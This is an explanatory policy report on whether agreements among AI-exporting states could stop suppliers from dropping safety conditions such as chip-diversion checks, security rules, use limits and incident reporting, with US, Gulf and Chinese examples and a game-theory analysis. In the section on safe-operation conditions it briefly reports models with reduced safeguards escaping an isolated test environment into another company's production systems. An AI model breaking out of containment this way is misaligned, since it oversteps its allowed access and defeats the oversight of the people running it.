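# Could supplier agreements stop AI exporters from lowering safety conditions to win deals?

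## What are AI export deals, safety conditions and supplier agreements?

An AI export deal is a cross-border sale or transfer of AI chips, data centres, models or applications, often with the exporting government's backing. American and Chinese companies are the main rivals for these deals, and many of the buyers are governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Suppliers may attach safety conditions, which are terms that limit misuse, diversion, theft or unsafe operation of what they supply. These conditions can add to the buyer's expenses, cause delays or restrict what it can do, and a buyer who dislikes them may be able to go to a rival. Suppliers might then drop the conditions to win sales. The question is whether exporting states could prevent this by agreeing on conditions that none of them will drop.

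In a hypothetical sale, a government wants to buy a national data centre with ten thousand AI chips, language models that answer citizens' questions about taxes and benefits, and an application that lets the police search camera footage for a face. Two suppliers bid. A supplier here means an exporting state together with the firms it licenses, finances or promotes. Supplier A wants to count the chips twice a year, sets security rules for the building and the models, forbids the police to search for a face without a judge's order, and requires the operator to report serious failures. Supplier B offers much the same equipment at much the same price, and its only condition is payment. If the buyer picks B because its terms are looser, B has undercut A. If A expects this, it can accept the loss or drop its own conditions before the buyer decides.

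### The layers of an export package

Companies often sell chips, cloud services and models separately, but the United States also promotes them as a bundle. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) asks American firms for "full-stack" packages with five layers: hardware and infrastructure, data pipelines, models, security measures, and applications. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a different set of five, starting with energy. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a model developer such as OpenAI, a cloud provider such as Microsoft and a chip company such as Nvidia might together build a data centre in one country and sell access to models there. Four layers are enough to show where a supplier keeps control after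 the sale: chips, the data centre or cloud, models, and applications.

Suppliers have the least control over buyers when the export is chips. Once the chips have arrived, the buyer can move them, rent them out or resell them, and the supplier learns of it only if somebody checks. Export controls on chips assume that officials can verify who uses a chip and detect its diversion through third countries, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide neither ability. A supplier can still refuse to sell the next generation of chips, but the buyer would keep those already delivered.

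A supplier's control over a data centre depends largely on who runs it. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found three arrangements among the clouds that American companies market to governments. The provider may own and run the cloud and add controls, such as a guarantee that data stays in the country. A local company may run it on the provider's technology. In France, for example, S3NS, which is majority-owned by the defence group Thales, runs a cloud supplied by Google. Or local staff may run the cloud on the buyer's premises, disconnected from the provider's network. The closer a buyer gets to full disconnection, the less the provider can see or switch off, though Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how complete the disconnection is in practice. Even in a cloud that Microsoft runs, the customer can hold the encryption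 keys and make its data unreadable to Microsoft. This protects the buyer from foreign snooping but would also make misuse harder for the supplier to notice.

A supplier's control over a model after a deal depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. A developer that hosts a model on its own or a partner's servers can withdraw it at any time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a case from June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce required the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, and run it without the developer's help. The supplier can write conditions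 into the licence but cannot enforce them by cutting off access.

A supplier's control over an application depends on its control over the layers beneath. If the police search for faces through Supplier A's cloud, A can suspend the service. But if A's engineers install the software on a server in police headquarters, A may have little to withhold except updates.

Many buyers don't want a supplier to be able to switch off their AI, but a supplier needs that power to enforce its conditions. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop about what countries want from AI suppliers, reports that the main international reaction to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models was concern about an American "kill switch", although the incident also drew attention to dangerous capabilities.

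### Four kinds of safety condition

Conditions against diversion and resale, such as Supplier A's twice-yearly count of the chips, keep the goods with the approved buyer. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make checks of this type compulsory. An amendment text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether exported advanced chips have been illegally diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that would count on-site audits at the buyer's premises as such a mechanism. In mid-November 2026, negotiators were still working on the bill as part of the annual defence bill. Another method, location verification, helps regulators determine where a chip is, as *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) explains. One version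 times how long the chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server.

Security conditions protect the data centre and what runs in it from physical and online intruders. Often the most valuable thing to steal is a closed model's weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, where the developer can't enforce its rules for customers. A contract might therefore limit who may enter the server rooms, require the weights to be encrypted, and require outside tests of the network. The International Trade Administration asks applicants to describe their security measures and to name the American cybersecurity standards, or comparable frameworks suited to the target market, that the measures meet.

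Limits on use restrict what the buyer may do with the goods, even if it keeps them secure. A supplier might rule out tracking political opponents or guiding weapons. The judge's order for face searches is another example. Such limits are easier to write for an application than for a data centre, because an application has a purpose and a data centre can run almost anything. IAPS sees an advantage in selling the whole stack for this reason. If American chips run only American models for applications named in advance, there is far less room for diversion or for uses that the United States opposes. IAPS adds that the programme leaves it unclear whether a consortium could later allow spare capacity to be used for other purposes.

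The remaining kind of condition concerns safe operation: testing before launch, monitoring, incident reports and updates. These matter even when nobody intends harm. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a large share of near-term risk lies in how organisations deploy and contain capable models, and they give an example from July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had escaped a test environment it believed was isolated and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. A reporting condition would require the operator of an exported system to tell the supplier about such an event. Advice is weaker than a condition because users can choose whether to follow it. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot warns in its release notes for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, that the model may take unexpected decisions on a user's behalf,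 and recommends explicit limits on its behaviour where an application needs them.

These conditions serve different people, and that affects who will defend each one when a sale is at stake.

| Condition | Supplier | Buyer's government | Buyer's citizens | Third countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against diversion and resale | Gains most: keeps chips from its adversaries | Gains little and has to admit inspectors | Gain little | The supplier's allies gain; states under export controls lose |
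| Security | Gains: protects its models and trade secrets | Gains: protects its data and services | Gain: their records stay private | Gain: thieves get no copy of a capable model |
| Limits on use | Gains mainly in reputation | Loses if it wants the forbidden use | Gain most from limits on surveillance and repression | Gain from limits on weapons |
| Safe operation | Learns of faults early, but pays for support | Gets a more reliable service, at some cost and delay | Gain when services that they depend on fail less | Gain where an accident or attack would cross borders |

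A supplier state has its own reasons to insist on conditions against diversion, and both sides of the contract want good security, even if they argue about who pays. Limits on surveillance are more likely to be weakened, because they mainly protect the buyer's citizens, who do not sign the contract, and the government that does sign may want to watch them. Conditions on safe operation fall somewhere in between. A buyer wants a tax service that works, but has less reason to pay for tests against dangers that would mostly affect other countries. The Stanford FSI memo reports that safety commitments framed around catastrophic risk have limited appeal in many parts of the world, where development and the economy come first. The risks that concern poorer countries include the loss of informal work, which none of the four kinds of condition addresses. The memo says this could change if powerful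 models spread and begin to cause serious harm across borders.

### Why buyers have a choice

"Global South" is a loose political label for the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. No official list exists. *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025) uses the term for countries such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. It treats the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia separately, as wealthy states that want to take part in developing the most advanced AI. It also suggests the Emirates as a partner in financing projects elsewhere.

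Price is one reason these buyers can shop around. Lu and Winter-Levy report that Chinese cloud providers in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones. China's state policy banks lend for digital infrastructure without demanding economic or political reforms, although the loans may carry unspoken expectations about foreign policy. Chinese firms have also been more willing to build data centres locally, which many governments want so that they can control their data. Chinese firms also offer open-weight models, which cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. Alibaba advertised its Qwen3 models as supporting 119 languages and dialects, against twelve for Meta's Llama 4. Lu and Winter-Levy are unsure that the Chinese models are that much better in those languages, but they take the claim as a sign of commercial interest in these markets.

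Buyers have fewer suppliers to choose from for some layers than for others. In July 2025, when Lu and Winter-Levy wrote, only the United States could export advanced AI chips in large quantities, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 59 per cent of the world's capacity in very large data centres. A year later, Meinhardt and colleagues still found no provider outside the United States that matched the scale of the big American ones. But a tax helpline does not need the best model, and "good enough" models can run on less advanced chips. If Supplier A is American, it can probably insist on its chip counts for longer than on its rule on face searches, because the buyer may find an adequate police application in several places.

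### Export credits and supplier agreements

A data centre is expensive, and the buyer will often need to borrow. An export credit is a government-backed loan, guarantee or insurance that helps a foreign buyer pay for a country's exports. Export credit agencies provide these. According to *Export credits*, from the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries), an agency may be a government institution or a private company acting for the government. Supplier B's agency could lend the buyer the price of the data centre directly. It could also leave the lending to a commercial bank and promise to cover the bank's loss if the buyer stops paying, which is called "pure cover". Either way, the buyer may get better credit terms, such as a longer loan, a smaller share of the price due up front or a later start to repayments. UK Export Finance,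 the British agency, tells exporters that it can usually support longer credit than the commercial market offers.

Governments can undercut one another on export credit as well as on safety. The Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits, in force since April 1978, limits how generous the credit terms may be. Its purpose, according to the current text (OECD, 2026), is for exporters to compete on the quality and price of their goods rather than on the most favourable official finance. The same text describes the Arrangement as a gentlemen's agreement, which states treat as a commitment although it is not legally binding. OECD's *Arrangement and sector understandings* lists eleven participants, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not China. The Arrangement does not apply to military equipment.

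The Arrangement is one example of a supplier agreement, an understanding among exporting states on the least strict terms that any of them will offer buyers. An agreement on AI exports would set such a minimum for safety conditions. Suppose the governments behind Supplier A and Supplier B had both accepted an agreement that required a judge's order for face searches. Both bids would then include the same rule, and the buyer would have to choose on price, quality or service. States that have accepted an agreement are its participants. A supplier that has not is an outsider and could still bid with a police application that allows face searches without a judge's order.

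## What conditions do AI exporters attach now, and are they lowering them to win deals?

The United States attaches most of its conditions to advanced chips, and those conditions mainly guard against diversion and theft. China appears to ask less of its buyers, although few of its contracts are public. Since 2025, the American government has loosened some chip rules and tightened others. It is hard to tell whether competition with China caused the loosening, because officials usually give several reasons.

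### American chip rules since January 2025

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for exporting advanced chips to the whole world and added one for the weights of the most capable closed models. The rule largely exempted eighteen close allies and kept the existing near-ban on sales to China. It placed most other countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya and the Gulf states, in a middle tier.

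Under ordinary licences, a middle-tier country could import up to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, not counting small orders. A data-centre company that wanted more could apply to become a "validated end user", which would let it import chips without a licence for each shipment. In return, its data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the security standard for cloud services that hold the American government's most sensitive unclassified data. It also had to report on its chips and guard against Chinese access to them. A company from the United States or an allied country had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in those countries and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country.

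No buyer ever had to meet these terms. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that the ceilings would push middle-tier countries towards Chinese suppliers. In May, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to start, the Department of Commerce announced that it would withdraw the rule. The department said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026. It did so in a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the department never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

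Older licensing rules stayed in force. They covered chips bound for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which is why, as IAPS explains, exports to those countries required special deals in May 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* describes official guidance that the rules also require a licence for chips going anywhere outside the United States to a company whose headquarters or parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. But a local company in Malaysia or Brazil could buy the same chips without a licence, so the American government had no licence to attach conditions to.

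The November 2026 rule narrows both gaps. Exporters now need a licence to supply foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and data centres that already do this have 90 days to obtain one. Exporters also need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files reports. The bureau says it may impose import restrictions or tougher licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as coming amid worldwide attention to chip smuggling and predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress.

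### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to help American companies sell AI abroad. Competition with China shaped its design. According to IAPS, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that governments in the Global South often struggle with the variety of American products, while Chinese companies sell turnkey packages that are easy to understand.

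Consortia of companies apply with a package. Those that Commerce selects may get help from American diplomats, faster review of export licences and referrals to government lenders such as the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the American export credit agency. By IAPS's figures from 2025, EXIM could lend about $100 billion more before reaching its legal limit. The law firm Pillsbury reports that EXIM launched an initiative called ExportAI in May 2026 to support exports that Commerce has selected.

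The call for proposals, which the International Trade Administration kept open from April to June 2026, contains more rules about ownership than about safety.

| Requirement | Type | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security measures | Safety condition | Applicants describe their own measures and the standards these meet |
| Compliance with export controls | Safety condition | Applicants identify sensitive goods, destinations, users and uses, and describe how they will comply; preliminary information is enough if they have no buyer yet |
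| American hardware | Content rule | Hardware should be at least 51 per cent American by value, but a package below this can still qualify |
| American models | Ownership rule | Americans must own at least 51 per cent of the model's owner; an American company can instead deploy and support another country's open-weight model, but not a Chinese one |
| American lead company | Ownership rule | The lead company must be American and have no foreign parent |
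| No "countries of concern" | Ownership rule | No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from China, Russia, Iran or three other named countries, or be under their control |

Commerce can make exceptions to the hardware and model rules for a foreign "national champion", but only for sales in that company's home country. A French model developer, for example, could supply a package for France.

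Ownership rules may help security a little by keeping Chinese subcontractors out of the data centre, but they put no limits on the buyer. The call doesn't require a consortium to test models before launch, report serious failures or restrict a buyer's surveillance. Officials consider the likely users and uses of a package when deciding whether it serves the national interest, but they have no fixed scoring formula. IAPS had listed detailed security requirements among the things to look for in the call, but the call only names two American cybersecurity frameworks as examples.

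Each applicant must also name its foreign competitors in the target market. An application is generally stronger if American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. The programme therefore directs government help to the sales where suppliers have the most reason to loosen their terms.

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). Officials said this exceeded their expectations, but former Commerce officials said they had expected far more, according to a Politico report cited in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi. On 16 November 2026 Commerce named the first 33 consortia. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts nineteen lead companies among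 them, including Microsoft and IBM, and notes that selection brings government support rather than a contract. An executive order has since replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, so the programme is now called the American SI Exports Program.

A second phase, with applications from 30 November, supports single deals. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that these applicants need not offer the full stack. A company could therefore seek support for a sale of chips alone. That may weaken the safety advantage IAPS saw in complete packages, where American chips would run only American models for purposes named in advance.

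The government could use its support to obtain better conditions, but only if companies need that support. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. GPPi also raises this possibility, and adds that Washington could require buyers of restricted chips to buy American technology for the other layers too, a condition that would protect American sales rather than safety.

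### The Gulf chip deals

The Gulf deals are the largest in which the American government has publicly attached security conditions to AI chips. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the region, the White House announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. It said the Emirates would bring their national security rules closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publishing the requirements as part of a clearer plan for exports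 to the Gulf.

A year later Commerce published slightly more about a deal with Qatar, in which it agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Of these, 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies run. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) lists requirements on physical access, remote access and "know your customer" checks, and says that earlier deals in the region also had rigorous security requirements. Customer checks matter because a Chinese company could rent the chips from abroad, which counting the chips in the building would not reveal. The Bureau of Industry and Security is to monitor compliance. The announcement does not mention surveillance, model testing or incident reports.

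In July 2026, between these two announcements, the United States loosened its export rules for the Emirates. It moved the country out of two groups that face tighter controls, one for chemical and biological weapons and one for missile technology, and into the group with the most favourable treatment. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the Emirati government and approved companies no longer need licences for AI chips. The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies such as Amazon and xAI.

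The change was narrower than some headlines suggested. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* disputes press reports that military goods, satellites and advanced computing hardware had all become licence-free. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a separate system for advanced computing, in which companies are approved one by one. Under that system the American government still decides who may receive the chips, but it no longer reviews each sale to an approved company, so it has fewer opportunities to add or tighten conditions.

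### What China offers, and on what terms

China's government combines training, infrastructure and diplomacy. In September 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented a plan at the United Nations to build AI capacity, promising ten training programmes by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. An August 2026 GPPi publication refers to its launch. Chinese companies supply much of the technology, and several have released open-weight models that, according to GPPi, compete near the frontier and are used worldwide.

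Infrastructure often comes with a loan. In 2021 Senegal opened a national data centre built with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment, and President Macky Sall ordered the government to move its data there from foreign servers. A purchase like this leaves the supplier less able to see or stop misuse, unless the contract gives it a continuing role.

Most of China's export restrictions protect its own security and technology. Since 2020 the government has required licences to export certain AI technologies, including some for personalised recommendations and speech synthesis. Exporters of goods with both civilian and military uses must provide documents about the buyer and the intended use. In 2023 the commerce ministry banned the export of any civilian drone for military purposes, which shows that China will limit how its exports are used when it sees a reason to. Its 2023 rules on generative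 AI, by contrast, apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A company that must pass a security assessment before launching a chatbot at home does not need one under those rules to offer the same chatbot only in Kenya.

Contracts are harder to examine. In *How China Lends* (2021), Anna Gelpern and colleagues studied 100 loan contracts between Chinese state-owned lenders and governments in 24 developing countries. Every contract in their sample signed after 2014 contained or referred to a confidentiality clause. These were general loans rather than AI deals, but AI infrastructure contracts may well have similar clauses. Chinese contracts may therefore contain safety conditions even though none are public. An American competitor would also have difficulty seeing the terms, and might loosen its own based on a guess about what the Chinese bidder had offered.

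### The Gulf states and India as suppliers

The Emirates now sell AI as well as buying it. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced plans for a geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya as part of a $1 billion package. In November 2025 the Emirati government announced another $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, has released the open-weight Falcon models. The Emirates still depend on the United States for chips, and American export controls continue to apply if an Emirati company re-exports those chips to a third country. The Emirates have more freedom over models and applications that they develop themselves.

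India's best-known digital exports are public systems for identity and payments. One of them is MOSIP, an open-source identity platform that the Philippines, Morocco and other countries have adopted. Each country's government installs and runs the platform itself, so safeguards depend mostly on that country's law. India would probably export AI for public services in a similar way. Its companies have begun to build models for Indian languages, and these models could also serve neighbouring countries.

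### What would prove undercutting

If Supplier B undercuts Supplier A on the police contract and A keeps its own terms, A's other customers still have their safeguards. The greater worry is that A will drop its own conditions in response. Proving that this has happened would require a named deal in which a supplier asked for a condition and then dropped it because a rival had not asked for it. Two successive drafts of A's offer could show that the rule on face searches had disappeared, and a memo or an official's testimony could show that A removed it to match B.

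No published AI export deal appears to meet this test, but that is only weak evidence that undercutting is rare. Bids are usually confidential, conditions dropped in negotiation don't appear in the final contract, and neither side has much reason to publicise that they were dropped. A supplier might also leave a condition out from the start because it expects to lose the deal otherwise, and then no draft would contain it.

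The US government came close to lowering safety conditions to win deals when it withdrew the Diffusion Rule. The rule's conditions would have applied to most of the Global South, and a major exporter had warned that they would send buyers to China. But the rule had not yet applied to any sale, and fear of Chinese competition was not the only reason for opposing it. Chip companies wanted to sell more, middle-tier governments resented their status, and a new administration was already undoing its predecessor's AI policy. Any of these might have been enough to end the rule. The withdrawal shows that American companies use competition as an argument against safety conditions and that officials hear it, but not that the argument decided the outcome.

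The easing for the Emirates involves real deals, but the official reasons do not include a rival's offer. Baker McKenzie summarises them as the country's status as a major defence partner, its role in Operation Epic Fury (the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026), its commitment to effective export controls and its close commercial ties with the United States. Critics suspect another motive. The rule promised favourable review of chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company with ties to the Trump family, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule. Either way, the reasons lie in alliance politics or domestic politics. China could not have supplied comparable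 chips in such quantities, so the Emirates had little to gain from threatening to buy elsewhere.

Competition played a clearer part in sales to China itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. Supporters of such sales, including Nvidia, had argued that a ban would hand the market to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The United States therefore loosened a restriction while a rival was ready to make the sale. But the restriction was close to a ban, and replacing a ban with reviewed sales can create conditions where none existed before. This is more an example of competition weakening export controls than of it weakening the terms of a deal.

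Some of the clearest changes in limits on use are in the licences of open-weight models, which anyone can read. Meta's policy for its Llama models forbids military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors, and in 2025 it extended access to allied governments in Europe and Asia. Its executives said that American open models needed to prevail over Chinese ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also loosened its limits, with less explanation. The licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited any military use and some fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. A month later DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no limits on use, and it then released an updated V3 under the same licence.

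Meta relaxed a limit on use and explicitly referred to Chinese competitors, which are two elements of the test. But there was no rival bid, and the new users were governments that Meta had its own reasons to please. DeepSeek may simply have wanted developers to adopt its models, and many developers prefer a short, familiar licence. Neither company gave up much control in practice, since a company that releases open-weight models can hardly enforce such terms.

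Some suppliers treat conditions as a selling point. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) advertises "secure, scalable AI systems" for trusted partners. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42 presented even the easing of controls as a gain for security, though Core42 benefits from the change. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024 is better evidence. G42 had been removing Chinese equipment from its systems under American pressure, and the deal came with binding assurances to the U.S. and UAE governments about security and responsible use. G42 accepted stricter terms, instead of being offered looser ones, because it badly wanted technology that only American companies could provide.

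### What surveillance exports show

Surveillance systems have been exported for longer than language models, and their rival suppliers are closer in quality, so if looser terms win sales, the effect should be easiest to see in the surveillance market.

Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2019) drew on public sources and found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. Chinese companies had supplied the technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32, and Feldstein reported that Chinese sellers often offered cheap loans with their equipment. Advanced democracies were more likely to use AI surveillance than closed autocracies (51 per cent against 37 per cent). The index did not separate legitimate uses from abusive ones, so these figures don't show how often the technology was abused.

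In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman assembled a database of international AI deals to study which governments buy from which countries. In an earlier version, they counted 201 exports of facial recognition by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States, or in imports of other advanced technologies from China.

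This is the strongest statistical evidence consistent with undercutting. If China were just cheaper, or closer to these governments politically, one might expect the same pattern in other Chinese technologies. But the database records sales, not contract terms. Chinese companies may have won because years of selling to China's police had given them better products for this purpose. A government facing protests may also want cameras quickly and look for any willing seller, without ever receiving a stricter offer from an American company.

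Buyers' wishes also matter. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, in *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports* (2020), found that more than 80 countries had adopted Chinese surveillance platforms since 2008, and she urged policymakers to pay attention to why local officials want them, including concerns such as crime. A mayor who has promised safer streets may see a requirement to get a judge's order for every face search as an obstacle. If all suppliers insisted on it, the mayor might accept it, buy fewer cameras or ask a local company to build the system. Undercutting makes a difference only if the mayor would otherwise have accepted the requirement or bought fewer cameras.

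Nor did democratic suppliers always impose safety conditions that China could undercut. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that companies from France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold digital surveillance tools to public bodies in China, and that European export rules had failed to control such sales. Spyware, which secretly takes over a target's phone, is an even clearer example. Feldstein and Brian Kot, in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (2023), identified 74 governments that had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones since 2011. Of these governments, 44 were autocracies, and 56 had bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it.

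Israel later tightened its rules, reportedly cutting the list of countries eligible to buy its cyber tools from 102 to 37 in November 2021, weeks after the United States blacklisted the Israeli spyware company NSO Group. It gave up potential sales even though companies in other countries could compete for them. Pressure from the United States, an ally whose market and goodwill Israel needed, seems to have outweighed the fear of losing customers.

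### Which conditions have held

Conditions against diversion have held best, despite the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule adds a licence requirement for Brazil and Indonesia, which GPPi names among the large markets where Chinese technology companies are already well established. If the United States were dropping safeguards wherever China competes, one would expect it to drop them there. But the condition survives partly because companies with an American parent are exempt, including the strongest ones. An American cloud provider can still build in Jakarta without a licence, while an Indonesian competitor has to wait for one.

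Security conditions have a mixed record. The Gulf deals include them, and the American government has promised to monitor compliance in Qatar. Where no licence is needed, the exports programme largely lets the consortium propose its own protections. A company that wants to guard its model weights will propose a lot of protection, but it has less reason to pay to protect a foreign ministry's records.

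Limits on how customers use the technology are weaker. Exporters of surveillance technology often set none, and Meta and DeepSeek loosened the limits in their licences within a few months of each other. The published terms of the Gulf deals cover who may access the chips, but do not cover what an approved customer may do to its own citizens.

Export deals rarely include conditions on safe operation. American and Chinese developers test their models, and some publish the results, but neither government has made testing, incident reports or updates a standard term of sale abroad. A supplier agreement could build on rules the United States already enforces against diversion, but for safe operation and most limits on surveillance it would have to introduce a minimum that few exporters have ever applied.

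## Why would rivals undercut each other, and when can an agreement stop them?

No published AI deal proves that a supplier dropped a safety condition to match a rival, but simple arithmetic shows why suppliers might do so even if they would all rather keep it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar pattern in AI policy generally, in which every major player says it supports "responsible AI" but governments put off firm limits because each wants the lead. Research on export credit quantifies a version of this pattern.

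### A two-country example

Levit (2004), in *The Dynamics of International Trade Finance Regulation*, imagines two countries competing for a $1,000 export. Each can subsidise the buyer's loan at a cost of $100. If both subsidise or neither does, each has an even chance of winning the sale. If only one subsidises, its chance rises to 75 per cent. Levit counts a lost sale as a loss of $1,000, so when neither subsidises, each expects to lose $500. A country that subsidises alone expects to lose $350, which is a quarter of $1,000 plus the $100 subsidy.

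| | Y does not subsidise | Y subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| **X does not subsidise** | X loses $500, Y loses $500 | X loses $750, Y loses $350 |
| **X subsidises** | X loses $350, Y loses $750 | X loses $600, Y loses $600 |

Country X does better by subsidising, whatever Y does. If Y holds back, X loses $350 instead of $500, and if Y subsidises, X loses $600 instead of $750. Y faces the same choice, so both subsidise and each expects to lose $600. Each side's best choice leaves both with the same even odds as before, but $100 worse off than if they had both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

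Levit wrote about loans. This report adapts her analysis by treating dropping a safety condition as a subsidy, and the calculations below that use this adaptation are also the report's own. Suppose that Suppliers A and B both start by offering the police contract with the rule that a judge must approve each face search. The contract is worth $1,000 to each supplier. Each values the rule at $100, perhaps because it fears for its reputation or because its government worries about abuse. Dropping the rule adds 25 percentage points to a supplier's chance of winning, which is worth $250. A supplier that values the rule at less than $250 will therefore drop it, even though both suppliers would be better off if both kept it.

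Levit also tries other costs for the subsidy. At $200, both countries still subsidise, but an agreement would save each of them $200 instead of $100. Similarly, a serious accident that made suppliers value safeguards more could give them a stronger reason to agree, but they would still be tempted to cheat.

In another variant, the subsidy costs the United States $100 and the United Kingdom $300. The United Kingdom then stops subsidising even without an agreement, so the United States has no reason to promise anything in return. The American rules against chip diversion may be a similar case. If the United States would keep them whatever China did, China benefits from American restraint without having to offer any of its own.

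### Repeated deals and hidden cheating

Levit doubts that a game played once can explain much. Subsidy costs in most large exporting countries had fallen to their old levels by 1977, yet governments went on to deepen their cooperation. Suppliers also deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats today may suffer for it later.

Suppose that A and B both keep the condition until one of them drops it, after which neither ever keeps it again. The supplier that drops it first gains $150 in that deal, because it expects to lose $350 instead of $500, but loses an extra $100 in every later deal. Whether it comes out ahead depends on how much weight it puts on the next deal relative to the current one. At a weight of 0.6, it treats a $100 loss in the next deal like a $60 loss now, a $100 loss in the deal after that like $36, and so on. These future losses add up to $150, the same as the gain.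 Both suppliers therefore keep the condition if each has a weight of at least 0.6. A government that expects to lose the next election may have a lower weight, and so may a company that thinks the first national data centre will decide who supplies a country for decades.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If B discovers the cheating only after four deals, A gains $150 four times before it loses anything. The fourth power of the weight must then be at least 0.6, so the weight must be at least about 0.88. If the cheating stays hidden for ten deals, the weight must be at least about 0.95. This is a problem for AI exports because their contracts are often confidential.

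Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar effect in a model of two companies that develop AI and share the risk of a disaster. Each can hide its progress from the other for a fixed time (the delay). When the risk is low, the companies race however short the delay is. When the risk is high enough, they can restrain themselves however long the delay is. At risk levels in between, restraint can last only if the delay is short. But for any delay, racing is also a stable outcome, since a company that expects its rival to race does best to race too. Undercutting is likewise a stable outcome for A and B. Repeated deals make restraint possible, but each supplier also has to expect it of the other, and a public agreement could help create that expectation.

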